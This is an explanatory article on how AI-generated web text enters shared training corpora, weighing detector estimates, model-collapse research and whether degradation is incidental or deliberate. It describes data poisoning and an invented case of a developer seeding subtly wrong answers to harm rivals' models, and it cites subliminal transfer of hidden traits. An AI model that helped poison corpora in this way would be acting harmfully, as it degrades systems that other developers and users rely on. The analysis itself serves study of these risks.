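# Telling incidental pollution of AI training data from deliberate harm to rivals

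## The shared training corpus and the ways it can be degraded

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write from an enormous body of existing text called its training corpus. During training, the developer runs the model over this text and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. Visokay, Pan and colleagues note in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that the public web is the largest source of such text. They estimate that about a quarter of the pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained writing that language models had produced or edited.

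If AI-generated text is worse training material than the human writing it displaces, everyone who trains models on web data is affected. This can happen as an unintended side effect of ordinary activity, or someone could do it deliberately to make competitors' models worse. Both produce the same sort of page in the same archive, so investigators can seldom tell from the page alone whether the harm was deliberate.

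### From web page to model

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. The best-known public collection of these copies belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages, and anyone can download the full archive of over ten petabytes for free. Common Crawl says its crawler obeys robots.txt, the file that lists which pages a site's owner doesn't want crawled. The collection is far from a complete copy of the web. It leans towards English and towards domains that many other sites link to, and according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), large sites such as Facebook and the New York Times were blocking the crawler from most or all of their pages.

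Common Crawl deliberately removes very little, on the principle that researchers can do more with uncurated data. Someone studying hate speech, for instance, needs the hate speech to be there. Model developers don't want it, so they filter the data themselves. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes filtering 252.6 billion documents extracted from 104 crawls, dating from mid-2013 to late 2024. Removing pages with banned words in their web addresses cut the pool by about 1%. All the rule-based filters together removed 76%, and a filter for English removed another 2.5%, leaving roughly 54 billion documents for the later stages.

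Competing developers start from many of the same web pages, partly because of price and partly because there is only one public web. A company that runs its own crawler reaches the same sites. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 took more than 80% of its training text from filtered Common Crawl data, and Google and Meta built models on the same archive. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation count in which at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 had trained on filtered versions of its data.

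Those figures are old for the field. Newer evidence comes from the summaries of training data that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl and the company's own crawler, GPTBot. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl and a crawler called ClaudeBot. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes public web documents and Google's own crawlers but does not mention Common Crawl.

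Nobody outside the companies can measure how far these corpora overlap. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, evaluated 38 of the summaries. According to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most providers name Common Crawl without saying which version they used, and none lists the specific sites it crawled. OpenAI published its Astra summary a month later with the same two gaps. "Shared" therefore means only that several developers draw on the same public web. They may keep quite different text after filtering, and a developer with a better filter suffers less from the same bad text.

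It is doubtful that the usual filters catch machine-written pages. A list of banned words or a test for English will not flag a tidy English paragraph written by a chatbot. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation judged that the filters used to make popular versions of Common Crawl mostly targeted pornography and boilerplate such as menu text. Large developers may well do more now. OpenAI and Google both report quality filtering and deduplication, but neither company says in its summary whether it tries to remove model-written text.

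### How chatbot output gets there

Synthetic text is text that a language model wrote or substantially edited. It enters the shared corpus when someone asks a chatbot for a product description, or for an answer to a stranger's question on a forum, and puts the result on a website. Some weeks later a crawler copies the page, and any developer who uses that crawl may train on the text, including the developer whose chatbot wrote it. That developer supplied the tool, but the user or the site's owner published the text.

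The pattern of growth fits this account. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages and sorted their domains by PageRank, a measure of how heavily other well-linked domains link to a domain. The two least-linked tiers account for about four-fifths of the rise in synthetic text since December 2021. These tiers consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. They also hold about 70% of all the pages, so their share of the rise is only modestly larger than their share of the sample. The location of the text does not establish who put it there or why. A covert campaign would favour obscure domains too, though the ordinary reason for text on a small business's site is that the business wanted a website.

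Model output also enters training by two private routes. OpenAI and Anthropic both train on some of their users' conversations, depending on the users' settings, and both have models write training examples. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of such examples for GPT-6 Astra. A developer that trains on its own bad material hurts itself first, so it has a strong reason to check that material, but the shared corpus has no comparable protection.

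Economists call this gap an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on others and is not included in the price the decision-maker faces. Whether the roofer pays for a chatbot subscription or uses a free one, the price does not include his page's effect on next year's models. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) describes a related case. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that 65% of its most expensive traffic came from crawlers. Wikimedia pays for the extra capacity, though presumably nobody who runs a crawler intended to burden it.

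Incidental pollution is the worsening of the shared corpus as an unintended by-product of people using and publishing model output. Some of it happens because people add less to the corpus. Noroozian and colleagues cite research in which activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell by 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to counterparts in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available. People who ask a chatbot their questions no longer post them, or the answers, where a crawler can find them.

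Model collapse and data poisoning are also common terms in this debate. Model collapse is a loss of quality or diversity in successive generations of models trained on the output of earlier ones. Noroozian and colleagues describe the result as AI that grows more repetitive, more biased and less capable. Other authors define collapse differently, so a claim that it has or hasn't occurred means little without a definition. Data poisoning is the practice of deliberately placing text in a corpus so that models trained on it behave worse or differently. Collapse is a kind of damage and poisoning is a deliberate method, but neither term specifies a motive, so neither settles the question of blame, though people sometimes use them as if they did.

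### Four cases in place of "accident or malice"

A developer can know that its product degrades the training corpus, wish nobody harm, and carry on. Asking whether the damage was accidental or malicious doesn't account for this case. Three narrower questions work better: whether harm was one of the actor's aims, whether the actor gave something up to cause it, and whether the actor expected to gain from it.

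Most acts have several consequences that the actor foresees, so "purpose" needs a definition. Here, a harm is a purpose of an act if the actor chose the act at least partly to cause that harm, and so would have had less reason to act without it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Case | Was the harm a purpose? | Did the actor pay for it? | Did the actor expect to gain from it? | Example |
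|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowing side effect | No | No | No | A hair salon publishes a chatbot's page on winter hair care; the owner has never heard of training data. |
| Known but unpriced side effect | No | No, or only a small part | No, the gain comes from the product | A developer sells a chatbot knowing that its output will land in the next crawl, and does nothing about it because most of the damage falls on others. |
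| Strategic sabotage | Yes | Yes, at the start | Yes | A developer pays for thousands of pages of subtly wrong programming answers, keeps them out of its own corpus, and waits for customers to leave rivals whose models learned from them. |
| Spite | Yes | Yes | No | The founder of a bankrupt AI company spends his last savings on filling the web with nonsense so that his former competitors' next models suffer. |

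The three questions do not separate the first two rows, which differ only in what the actor knew. That difference matters for blame and in practice. Telling the salon owner about training data might change what she does, whereas the developer already knows but lacks a reason to act. The developer saves the cost of prevention and would save just as much if the damage fell on nobody, so the harm is not its purpose, even though it foresaw the harm.

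Strategic sabotage is deliberate harm to a rival that the actor expects to bring a net gain. Spite is harm to another that also leaves the actor worse off on balance in absolute terms, even if the actor gains relative to its rivals. Suppose a developer spends ten million dollars on an attack that costs each of its rivals fifty million, and earns nothing back. Its relative payoff (its own payoff minus the average payoff of its rivals) has risen by forty million, but the attack was spite because the developer is ten million poorer. If its better relative position later wins it customers worth more than the ten million, as it expected, the same attack was sabotage. An observer who sees only the spending cannot yet tell whether the attack was spite or sabotage.

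Known side effects are harder to distinguish from sabotage. Some developers may be shielded emitters, meaning that they suffer less than their rivals from the synthetic text they release, for example because they can recognise their own output and remove it before training. A shielded emitter gains on its rivals through pollution without any extra effort. If it would have released the same product in the same way had its rivals been unharmed, it belongs in the second row. Once it starts refusing easy precautions because it welcomes the damage to rivals, it belongs in the third row, though outsiders may see no difference.

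Noroozian and colleagues mention a practice that fits the scheme badly. Some website owners and artists use adversarial techniques to make their content unusable for AI training, with tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, both made for images. By the three questions this looks like sabotage, because the owner wants the crawled copy to be harmful or useless, makes some effort to achieve that, and hopes to gain by keeping the work out of a model. But the owner is usually defending property against a company that took it without asking, and the two may not be competitors. The four cases describe developers and their rivals, so self-defence by third parties needs a separate judgment.

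### Three senses of "deliberate harm"

People who argue about whether a harm was deliberate often mean different things by "deliberate". For example, several developers might each keep private the tool that recognises their own chatbot's output, so that rivals can't filter that output from their corpora.

The practice is deliberate harm in the sense of intention if someone with the power to decide meant it to hurt rivals. A memo saying so would be strong evidence. It is harmful in the sense of function if it spreads or persists because it hurts competitors, even though nobody planned it. For example, one company might keep its tool private out of habit and grow because its rivals' models got worse, and others might then copy whatever the successful company did. No such memo would exist, and every employee could truthfully deny any hostile aim. The practice is harmful in the sense of mere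 effect if it only leaves rivals worse off.

Disciplines differ in whether they focus on effects or intent. Biologists classify behaviour by its effects on the actor and the recipient, and call it spite when both lose. W. D. Hamilton's theory explains how such behaviour can evolve without conscious intent. In some parasitic wasps, for example, a larva that never reproduces attacks its neighbours in the host. Biologists count this as spite, though nobody supposes that the larva means any harm. Lawyers who want to know whether an injury was deliberate ask what the person meant to do. A biologist and a lawyer could therefore agree on every fact about a developer but disagree about whether it acted spitefully.

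From here on, "deliberate" means that someone intended the harm, as it does in law. Strategic sabotage and spite both require intent. If a practice functions to hurt competitors, or merely has that effect, without anyone intending it, the harm counts as a side effect, though it can be as damaging as an attack.

### The order of work

An investigation into suspected pollution of a training corpus should establish the damage before it considers motive. This means finding out how much synthetic text the corpus contains and, separately, whether models trained on it are worse than they would otherwise have been. If the corpus contains plenty of synthetic text but the models are no worse, it has not been degraded, though a failed attack may still be worth investigating.

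The next step is to work out what each explanation predicts, before looking at the suspect. If the pollution is a side effect, the explanation should predict who produces it and how the amount changes when publishing gets cheaper. For sabotage, the predictions should cover how the saboteur would protect its own corpus and where it would recoup its spending. The test then has to use observations for which the predictions differ. A mass of chatbot text on small websites doesn't help, because all four cases can produce it.

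The remedy depends on whether the damage was incidental or deliberate. Making a developer pay for damage it has been ignoring gives it a reason to prevent that damage. The same charge may do little to deter an actor that was already willing to lose money to harm its rivals.

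## Establishing that the corpus is polluted and that it matters

Nobody can count synthetic pages directly, because web pages carry no reliable record of what wrote them. Researchers instead use detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a language model wrote or helped write a text. Three 2026 studies that ran detectors over large web archives estimated shares of 24%, 10% and 35%. Someone could cite whichever figure suits their argument, so it helps to know what each study counted.

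### Three measurements of the share

The most careful estimate comes from Visokay and colleagues, who used all 71 crawls that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026. From each crawl they drew about 20,000 domains across six tiers of PageRank, then picked pages at random within each domain. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which rules out login screens and menus. A plain random sample would have contained very few of the best-linked domains, so they oversampled those and corrected for it with weights.

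An estimated 24% of web pages were synthetic in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. It is 11.6% on the most central domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central ones.

The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, used the same archive. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) collected about 490,000 English-language pages from crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. Their detector flagged 10% of a random sample from July 2026. It flagged more than a third of the pages that had appeared since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

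Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, drew 33 monthly samples of web pages between August 2022 and May 2025 from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of pages. They used the oldest stored copy of each page to measure newly published material. They then ran a commercial detector, Pangram v3, on the longest paragraph of each English page, if that paragraph had at least 100 words. By mid-2025 the detector classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

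| Study | Pages counted | Detector | Corrected for detector errors? | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, old and new pages, August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | Yes | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | No | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, new pages only, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | No | About 35% |

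### Correcting a detector's count

A raw count goes wrong in two ways. The detector flags some human pages (false positives) and misses some synthetic ones (false negatives). Researchers who know how often each happens can work back to the true share. Write *r* for the share of all pages that the detector flags, *f* for the share of human pages it flags wrongly, *s* for the share of synthetic pages it catches, and *p* for the true share of synthetic pages. The flags come partly from synthetic pages and partly from human ones, so

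*r* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Visokay and colleagues measured both error rates for Open Pangram, a freely available detector. To estimate *f*, they ran it on crawls from before 2022, when the web had hardly any model-written text. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages, and practically all of those flags must have been mistakes. To estimate *s*, they ran it on text known to come from language models, and it caught 72.5% of the fully AI-generated English texts.

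Now suppose the detector flags 2,500 out of 10,000 English pages. Then *p* = (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045) = 0.30, so about 3,000 of the pages are synthetic, which is more than the raw count of 2,500. The detector caught roughly 2,190 synthetic pages, missed 830, and wrongly flagged 310 human pages.

When synthetic text is rare, the raw count is too high instead. If the detector flags 600 pages out of 10,000, the formula gives a true share of 2.2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flags are false. With these error rates, the raw count is too high when the flagged share is below about 14% and too low when it is above that.

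The study's model is a more elaborate version of this sum, combining two detectors and allowing the false-positive rate to vary with language, type of domain, PageRank tier and length of text. The rate varies widely. Open Pangram wrongly flags 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language, which make up a quarter of the archive. The false flags cluster on particular sites, which suggests the detector reacts to page templates as well as prose. To check whether the flagged pages from before 2022 might really contain early machine text, the researchers ran Pangram 4, a stronger commercial detector, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two pages, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

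It is harder to know how much the detectors miss, because that depends on which models wrote the text. Much of the test material came from 2023 models, while the web of August 2026 contains plenty of text from newer ones. Outside English, Open Pangram caught only 36.3% of the synthetic test texts, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages the tests didn't cover. The published margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, therefore looks narrow. It accounts for uncertainty in the estimated error rates, but not for differences between the test material and the web. If the newest models are harder to detect than the old ones, the true share is higher than 24%.

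### Why the three figures differ

The 35% figure is higher than the other two mostly because it covers only new pages, while they cover all pages. A crawl in 2026 still collects pages from 2012. If 70% of pages are older than ChatGPT and a third of the rest are synthetic, then only a tenth of all pages are synthetic. The Pew researchers found roughly this pattern in their own data, so their result is fairly consistent with that of Dolezal and colleagues.

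The gap between 24% and 10% is harder to explain. Pew looked only at English pages, but that doesn't account for the difference, because Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages is even higher, at 32.8%.

Detector errors don't explain the gap either, at least not in the obvious way. Correcting Pew's 10% with the formula and the error rates above gives 8%. Those rates may be wrong, since Pew's detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages in pre-ChatGPT crawls. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the corrected figure is 13%, and the detector would have to have caught only 28% of the synthetic pages for the true share to be 32.8%.

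Pew's lower figure could be the result of a stricter threshold for calling a page AI-written. Both teams ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages, yet one got 4.5% false positives and the other about 1%, so they can't have used it in exactly the same way. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives and more misses, both of which would lower Pew's figure. Bestvater and colleagues, the Pew team, also describe their count as pages with "significant" signs of AI authorship, whereas the other team counted any page its model judged to be AI-generated or AI-edited. The stricter threshold is an inference from the published numbers, and the teams' different rules for choosing pages may also contribute.

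The studies agree much more closely on the pattern than on the level of synthetic text. Both find about twice as much on .com domains as on .org domains, the least on .edu and .gov, and a share that is still rising. Someone judging a case can therefore rely on the trend, but should treat the level for English pages as somewhere between a tenth and a third.

Even an exact figure for the share of AI-generated text in the latest crawl would not give the share in any developer's training corpus. A developer that pools crawls going back to 2013, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, mixes the new pages with a decade of text from before ChatGPT. It then filters the text and may use some sources several times. All the studies also count pages, but a model trains on words, so a long page matters more than a short one.

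### What changed in the text itself

A web full of synthetic text could still be good training data. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about how synthetic text affects the web as a whole, measuring each feared effect month by month and checking whether it rose with the share of AI text.

The data supported two of the fears. In months with more AI text, pages were more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more cheerful in tone (0.56). The researchers found no significant correlation between AI text and factual errors, a lack of links to sources, repetitive padding or a uniform writing style. Yet of the American adults surveyed, 75% agreed that they were running into more false information as AI content spread, and 83% agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing.

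These are correlations across 33 months, so anything else that changed steadily over that period could have produced them. The result on meaning has some extra support, because AI pages were also 33% more similar to one another than human pages were, on the measure used. The negative results are not very strong either. With 33 data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The correlation for uniform style was 0.24, which is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one.

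The best evidence that the corpus has changed is a loss of variety. The theory of model collapse is also about variety.

### How a model loses rare content

Take a corpus of 20,000 documents, two of which describe an obscure technique for repairing clocks.

1. A developer trains a model on the corpus. Assume, generously, that it learns perfectly, so that one in 10,000 of the documents it writes describes the technique.
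2. The model writes 20,000 documents, and these become the next corpus. On average two of them will describe the technique, but the number varies by luck. The chance that none does is (1 − 1/10,000) raised to the power 20,000, which is about 13.5%.
3. The developer trains the next model on the new corpus alone. If the technique is missing from it, this model never learns it, and neither does any later one.
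4. If the technique survived, in one document or perhaps in four, the next round starts from that number and the same thing happens again.

The number of documents that describe the technique changes at random, but once it reaches zero it stays there. The chance that the technique has disappeared is about 54% after five generations and 71% after ten. Common knowledge is much less likely to disappear, because a topic that appears in 2,000 of the documents typically gains or loses around 40 of them, or 2%, in a generation.

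All of this happens even though every model in the example is perfect. Real models learn imperfectly, and Dolezal and colleagues cite research in which language models stay closer to the average of their training text than human writers do, which would speed up the loss.

The order in which problems appear matters to an investigator. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes an early phase in which rare patterns fade while average performance looks stable. Later generations produce a narrower range of text, get more facts wrong and, in extreme cases, write nonsense. A developer that tests its new model only on common questions could miss the early phase, so the tests have to include rare material.

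### The dispute over collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the idea widely known in 2024. According to *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), their work was the first to treat model collapse formally, and it demonstrated the effect in language models and in two kinds of simple statistical or image-type model. Each generation trained mostly or entirely on the previous generation's output, as in the clock example.

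Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this is an odd way to use data. Developers keep their human text and add to it whenever a new model comes along. When Gerstgrasser's team let the data accumulate this way, the models did not collapse.

The clock example shows why. If the original 20,000 documents stay in the corpus, so do the two that describe the technique, and the count can never reach zero. Each new batch of 20,000 is also a smaller share of the corpus (half after one round, a third after two, a quarter after three), so an unlucky batch shifts the overall frequencies less each time. If each generation of replacement adds one unit of random variation (measured as variance), ten generations add about ten units. With accumulation, the generations add 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which total 0.56 after ten generations and never exceed 0.65.

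Ott proved a similar result for two simplified settings, fitting a straight line and fitting a bell curve. In both, collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stays in use.

The web is closer to accumulation than to replacement, since Common Crawl's old crawls are still available. But those crawls protect only old knowledge, such as a clock technique described in 2015. A technique invented in 2026 appears only in pages from 2026 onwards, and about a third or more of the new English pages may be synthetic, so the developer has no clean reserve of recent material. None of the simplified models above covers knowledge that is both rare and new, which seems to be where real damage would be most likely to show up.

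Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues raised a different objection to the comforting view. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of that work, collapse can occur even when synthetic data is a very small part of the mix, and avoiding it requires the synthetic share to shrink towards zero.

This result is compatible with Gerstgrasser's because the two concern different kinds of error. Suppose someone is estimating an average whose true value is 100, and 1% of the data comes from a faulty source that averages 90. Collecting more data in the same proportions shrinks the random error toward zero, but the estimate settles at 99.9. It would get closer to 100 only if the share of faulty data fell. So a tiny share of synthetic data can permanently limit accuracy, though the limit may be too close to perfect to matter. Gerstgrasser's result is about whether errors build up from one generation to the next,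 which they don't have to do in this example.

Other theoretical results add to the confusion. Among those that Wang and colleagues review, Hengzhi He and colleagues proved that the error in estimating averages and spreads is smallest when real data gets a weight of about 62%, so the best mixture in that setting contains a good deal of synthetic data. Quentin Bertrand and colleagues argued that training stays stable if the ratio of synthetic to real data is below a threshold.

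In a 2025 position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature, some of which conflict. They argued that several of the best-known disaster scenarios depend on conditions that real developers can easily avoid, such as throwing away all the human data.

They seem to be right about the disasters. There is little reason to expect language models to degenerate into nonsense as long as developers keep their old human text. A smaller, more lasting loss of the Dohmatob kind is still possible in theory, but its size depends on how bad today's synthetic text is as training material, which researchers have to measure.

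### The experiment that seems to be missing

The natural test would be to train two models the same way on a recent crawl, one with the synthetic pages and one without, and see which is better. A short search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment. Large developers may have run one without publishing it, since they have the data and a strong reason to look.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines whether removing low-quality web pages before training is worthwhile. It reports that filtering seems to matter less as developers use more computing power, though it should still help when computing power is scarce. If the same held for synthetic text, a large developer could tolerate quite a lot of pollution. But the pages in the experiment date from before 2023, so most of the low-quality text in them was written by people. Such text is varied, whereas the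 complaint about synthetic text is that it is fluent and rather uniform, and a model might cope well with one and badly with the other. The experiments also cover only the first stage of training and one family of model designs.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, measured the effect of contamination on a model, on a very small scale. Their main aim was a screening method that scores a whole corpus instead of single pages. It compares the corpus with a sample of text written before chatbots on three features: the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much several small language models differ in their estimates of how predictable the text is. The method assumes that the pollution is incidental and that nobody is trying to fool it.

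To test whether contamination did any harm, the researchers put eight invented facts into a corpus that was 70% contaminated and split it into 37 pieces. They then trained a small model on it and asked for the facts. The model got all eight right when the contamination was repetitive text the researchers had written themselves, and seven when it came from another small model. Removing pieces, starting with the most suspicious, made no difference until the researchers had removed so much that they were deleting the facts themselves, and recall fell. The researchers attributed the lack of harm to a flaw in their test, because in such a small corpus the model saw each fact often enough to memorise it whatever else was there. The result therefore doesn't show that contamination is harmless in a real corpus, but it does show that a developer who removes more than the true amount of synthetic text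 starts to lose good material.

One problem with a full-scale version of the test is that the detector makes errors. Suppose 33% of a set of English pages is synthetic and a developer removes every page that Open Pangram flags. With the error rates above, 12% of the remaining pages would still be synthetic, and the developer would have thrown out 4.5% of the human pages. The experiment would then compare a heavily polluted corpus with a moderately polluted one, so it would probably understate the harm.

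The cleaned corpus would also be about a quarter smaller and contain fewer small-business pages. A fair comparison needs a third model, trained after removing the same number of pages at random from the same kinds of site. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the difference came from the synthetic text or from the missing small-business pages.

Even a perfect experiment would measure only the effect of the synthetic pages that are present. It would miss the damage from forum answers that people no longer write, because no filter can restore them.

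In a real case, there is good evidence that the web contains a lot of synthetic text and some evidence that this text is less varied than human writing. It is plausible but unproven that synthetic text has made current models worse than they would otherwise have been.

### Whose models get worse

If synthetic text does harm models, it matters whose models it harms. A developer whose output mainly damages its own next model has a reason to clean up and would be foolish to pollute on purpose. If the damage mainly reaches rivals, the developer has less reason to clean up and may benefit from polluting deliberately. Most model collapse experiments can't show who is harmed more, because they involve only one model trained on its own output.

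Wang and colleagues ran an experiment with three small chatbots, from Meta (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France). The models shared a pool of 20 human-written posts about cryptocurrencies. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool and wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin, and the researchers added the three new sentences to the pool. After 60 rounds the pool held 200 texts, 90% of them synthetic.

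The models began with different answers and ended with nearly identical ones. The measured distance between their average answers fell from over 20 to about 5. Each model also became more repetitive, with its 40 answers to the same question ending up close together. This happened to every model, including the ones reading mostly text from the other two.

This experiment supports only limited conclusions. The models read the pool just before answering, as a chatbot does when it searches the web, rather than training on it. This costs far less than retraining three models 60 times. Any group of writers who read the same hundred sentences might give similar answers, and the experiment had no comparison pool that grew by human posts instead. It covered only one question and measured similarity, not quality. It also didn't test each model on only its own output or only its rivals' output, which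 would show whether a model's output does more harm to that model or to its rivals.

Research suggests that hidden traits in a model's output mainly affect models from the same line. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write strings of numbers that never mentioned owls. A second model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, but only when both had started from the same base model (the network before a developer adapts it into a particular chatbot).

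If ordinary flaws spread in the same way, a developer's output is riskier for its own later models than for anyone else's. That is far from certain, because the second model trained on text from one source, whereas a crawl mixes the output of many chatbots with a majority of human pages. A developer's next model may also start from a new base, in which case it is no more closely related to the old one than a rival's model is. And this channel would add to the ordinary one, through which every model trained on bland or mistaken text learns the same blandness and mistakes. Dolezal and colleagues regard it as an open question whether collapse requires a model to train on output from its own line or also happens with a mixture of different models' output.

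Which companies are harmed also depends on how well each can filter out AI-generated text. Section 1's shielded emitter has an advantage only if it recognises its own text better than its rivals can. Dolezal and colleagues tested four detectors on text from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. One of them, Binoculars, was worst at detecting Claude's text and best at detecting GPT-4o's, so a rival relying on it would let more of Claude's text through. Pangram v3 did equally well on all three. A rival with a good detector can apparently remove most of a model's text without help from the model's developer, at least for models of that generation.

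Good detection costs money, however. Visokay and colleagues used Pangram 4 only for checks because its maker charges by the word. Open Pangram is free to license, but it processed only about 30 texts a second on their equipment. At that rate, processing the roughly 54 billion English documents that passed Olmo 3's first filters would take 57 years on one such setup, or three weeks on a thousand. Myakala and colleagues found that the most demanding part of their screening took 155 to 294 days per billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) on one processor core without the usual optimizations. Large developers can afford this but small ones may not be able to, so the burden of synthetic text could fall mostly on small developers and academic groups, whoever wrote it.

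An experiment could separate these possibilities by training the next models of two developers, A and B, on three corpora. One would include added text from A's current model, another the same amount from B's, and the third the same amount of human writing. If both kinds of synthetic text make the models equally worse, the harm is common to everyone who trains on it. If A's model is harmed most by A's text and B's by B's, each developer's output mainly harms its own models. If A's text harms B's model more than A's own, A has an advantage that it might know about. Repeating the comparison after each developer has applied its own filter would show how much of any advantage comes from being able to recognise the text.

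## What follows if the pollution is a side effect

If synthetic text makes models worse, developers will release more of it than is good for them as a group, even if none wants to harm another, because each counts only its own share of the damage. A small mathematical model with invented numbers shows how large the excess is and what it depends on.

### Five developers and one corpus

Each of *n* developers chooses a volume *x* of text to release through its chatbot. Releasing text earns money, with diminishing returns because the most valuable uses come first. Write this benefit as *ax* − *x*²/2, where *a* is roughly the value of the first unit. Every unit that anyone releases enters the shared corpus and costs every developer *d*, including the one that released it. If all the developers together release *X*, then each of them earns

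*ax* − *x*²/2 − *dX*.

One more unit brings a developer *a* − *x* in extra benefit and costs it *d*. A self-interested developer stops when the two are equal, at *x* = *a* − *d*. But the same unit costs the developers *nd* in total. If they agreed to maximise their joint earnings, each would stop at *x* = *a* − *nd*.

Now take five developers, with *a* = 10 and *d* = 1.

| What each developer takes into account | Volume each releases | Benefit to each | Damage to each | Earnings of each |
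|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage at all | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Its own damage | 9 | 49.5 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Everyone's damage | 5 | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 |

A developer can't fix this alone. If one of the five developers cuts its volume from 9 to 5 while the others stay at 9, its earnings drop from 4.5 to −3.5. Each of the other four gains 4, so the group as a whole gains 8.

Knowing about the damage moves each developer only from 10 units to 9, which removes a fifth of the excess. The remaining 4 units of excess come from damage that the developer knows about but doesn't bear.

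The model also predicts that a self-interested developer will release 9 whatever its rivals do and however badly they suffer, which will matter when the motive is in dispute. Even if all the rivals got perfect filters, it would still release 9. The volume changes only when the developer's own benefit or damage changes. For instance, if publishing gets cheaper and *a* rises from 10 to 11, the volume rises to 10.

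The gap between the self-interested volume and the joint optimum is (*n* − 1)*d*. This is also the damage that one unit does to the other developers, so a tax calculation would start from it. A single developer has no gap. With more developers, each would still release 9, but the joint optimum falls to 8 each with two developers and to zero with ten. The loss to each developer is half the square of the gap, which is 0.5 with two developers, 8 with five and 40.5 with ten. These figures assume that every newcomer releases as much text and suffers as much as the existing developers, which is hardly true of a small start-up.

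The numbers have no real-world units. Nobody has measured *d*, and until someone runs the training experiment described earlier, it isn't certain that *d* is above zero. The joint optimum counts only the developers' earnings, not the interests of readers and chatbot users, who might prefer more text or less.

### The users' part in the decision

In the model, developers choose the volume, but in reality the roofer decides to publish the page. One unit does 5 of damage in total, so if the developers passed all of it on to a million customers as slightly worse chatbots, each customer would lose 0.000005. Even a user who understood the problem perfectly would have no practical reason to publish less. So developers that care about their own share of the damage could still end up in the first row of the table, unless they restrain their customers through prices or rules.

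Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, modelled the choice from the creators' side. In one version, each creator competing for readers either puts effort into making content or has an AI make it with none. The AI's content is better when there is more human work to learn from, so each creator who switches makes the AI a little worse for all its users. That creator saves all the effort but bears only a small part of the harm. The AI's developer makes no decisions in this model. The researchers are still fairly optimistic and argue that human and AI content can coexist in a stable balance.

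Developers do control how often they retrain. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, modelled a chatbot that competes with a forum like Stack Overflow. The forum becomes less useful as people leave it, and the chatbot's answers go out of date between training runs, which cost money. In their worked example of 20 rounds, the most profitable schedule retrains the chatbot in seven rounds, while the best one for users retrains it in every round. They proved that in some cases the most profitable schedule leaves users worse off than if the chatbot had never existed. By the time the chatbot's answers are poor, the forum has emptied, so users have nowhere better to go. The company in this model is trying to earn revenue, not to hurt the forum.

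If many people share in the decision, charging the developer is only one of several options. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes Korinek and Lockwood's proposed "token tax" on the AI-generated text that developers sell to users. It would be easy to collect from a few large companies, but it would also apply to private emails and meeting notes that crawlers never reach, so it would be a rather imprecise charge for pollution. A charge on publishing would apply to the right text, but someone would have to collect it from millions of websites. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) makes a case for another option, paying human creators for work that is valuable as future training data.

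### An economy that runs short of new information

The five-developer model takes the damage as given. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), an economics paper, tries to explain the source and size of the damage.

In the paper's model, many small firms each guess something that keeps changing, such as what customers will want this year. A better guess makes a better product. A firm can use human labour, which produces a fresh but imperfect clue, or buy an AI, which combines the record of what all firms did in the past with a fresh clue of its own. The firm's action then goes into the record that next year's AI learns from.

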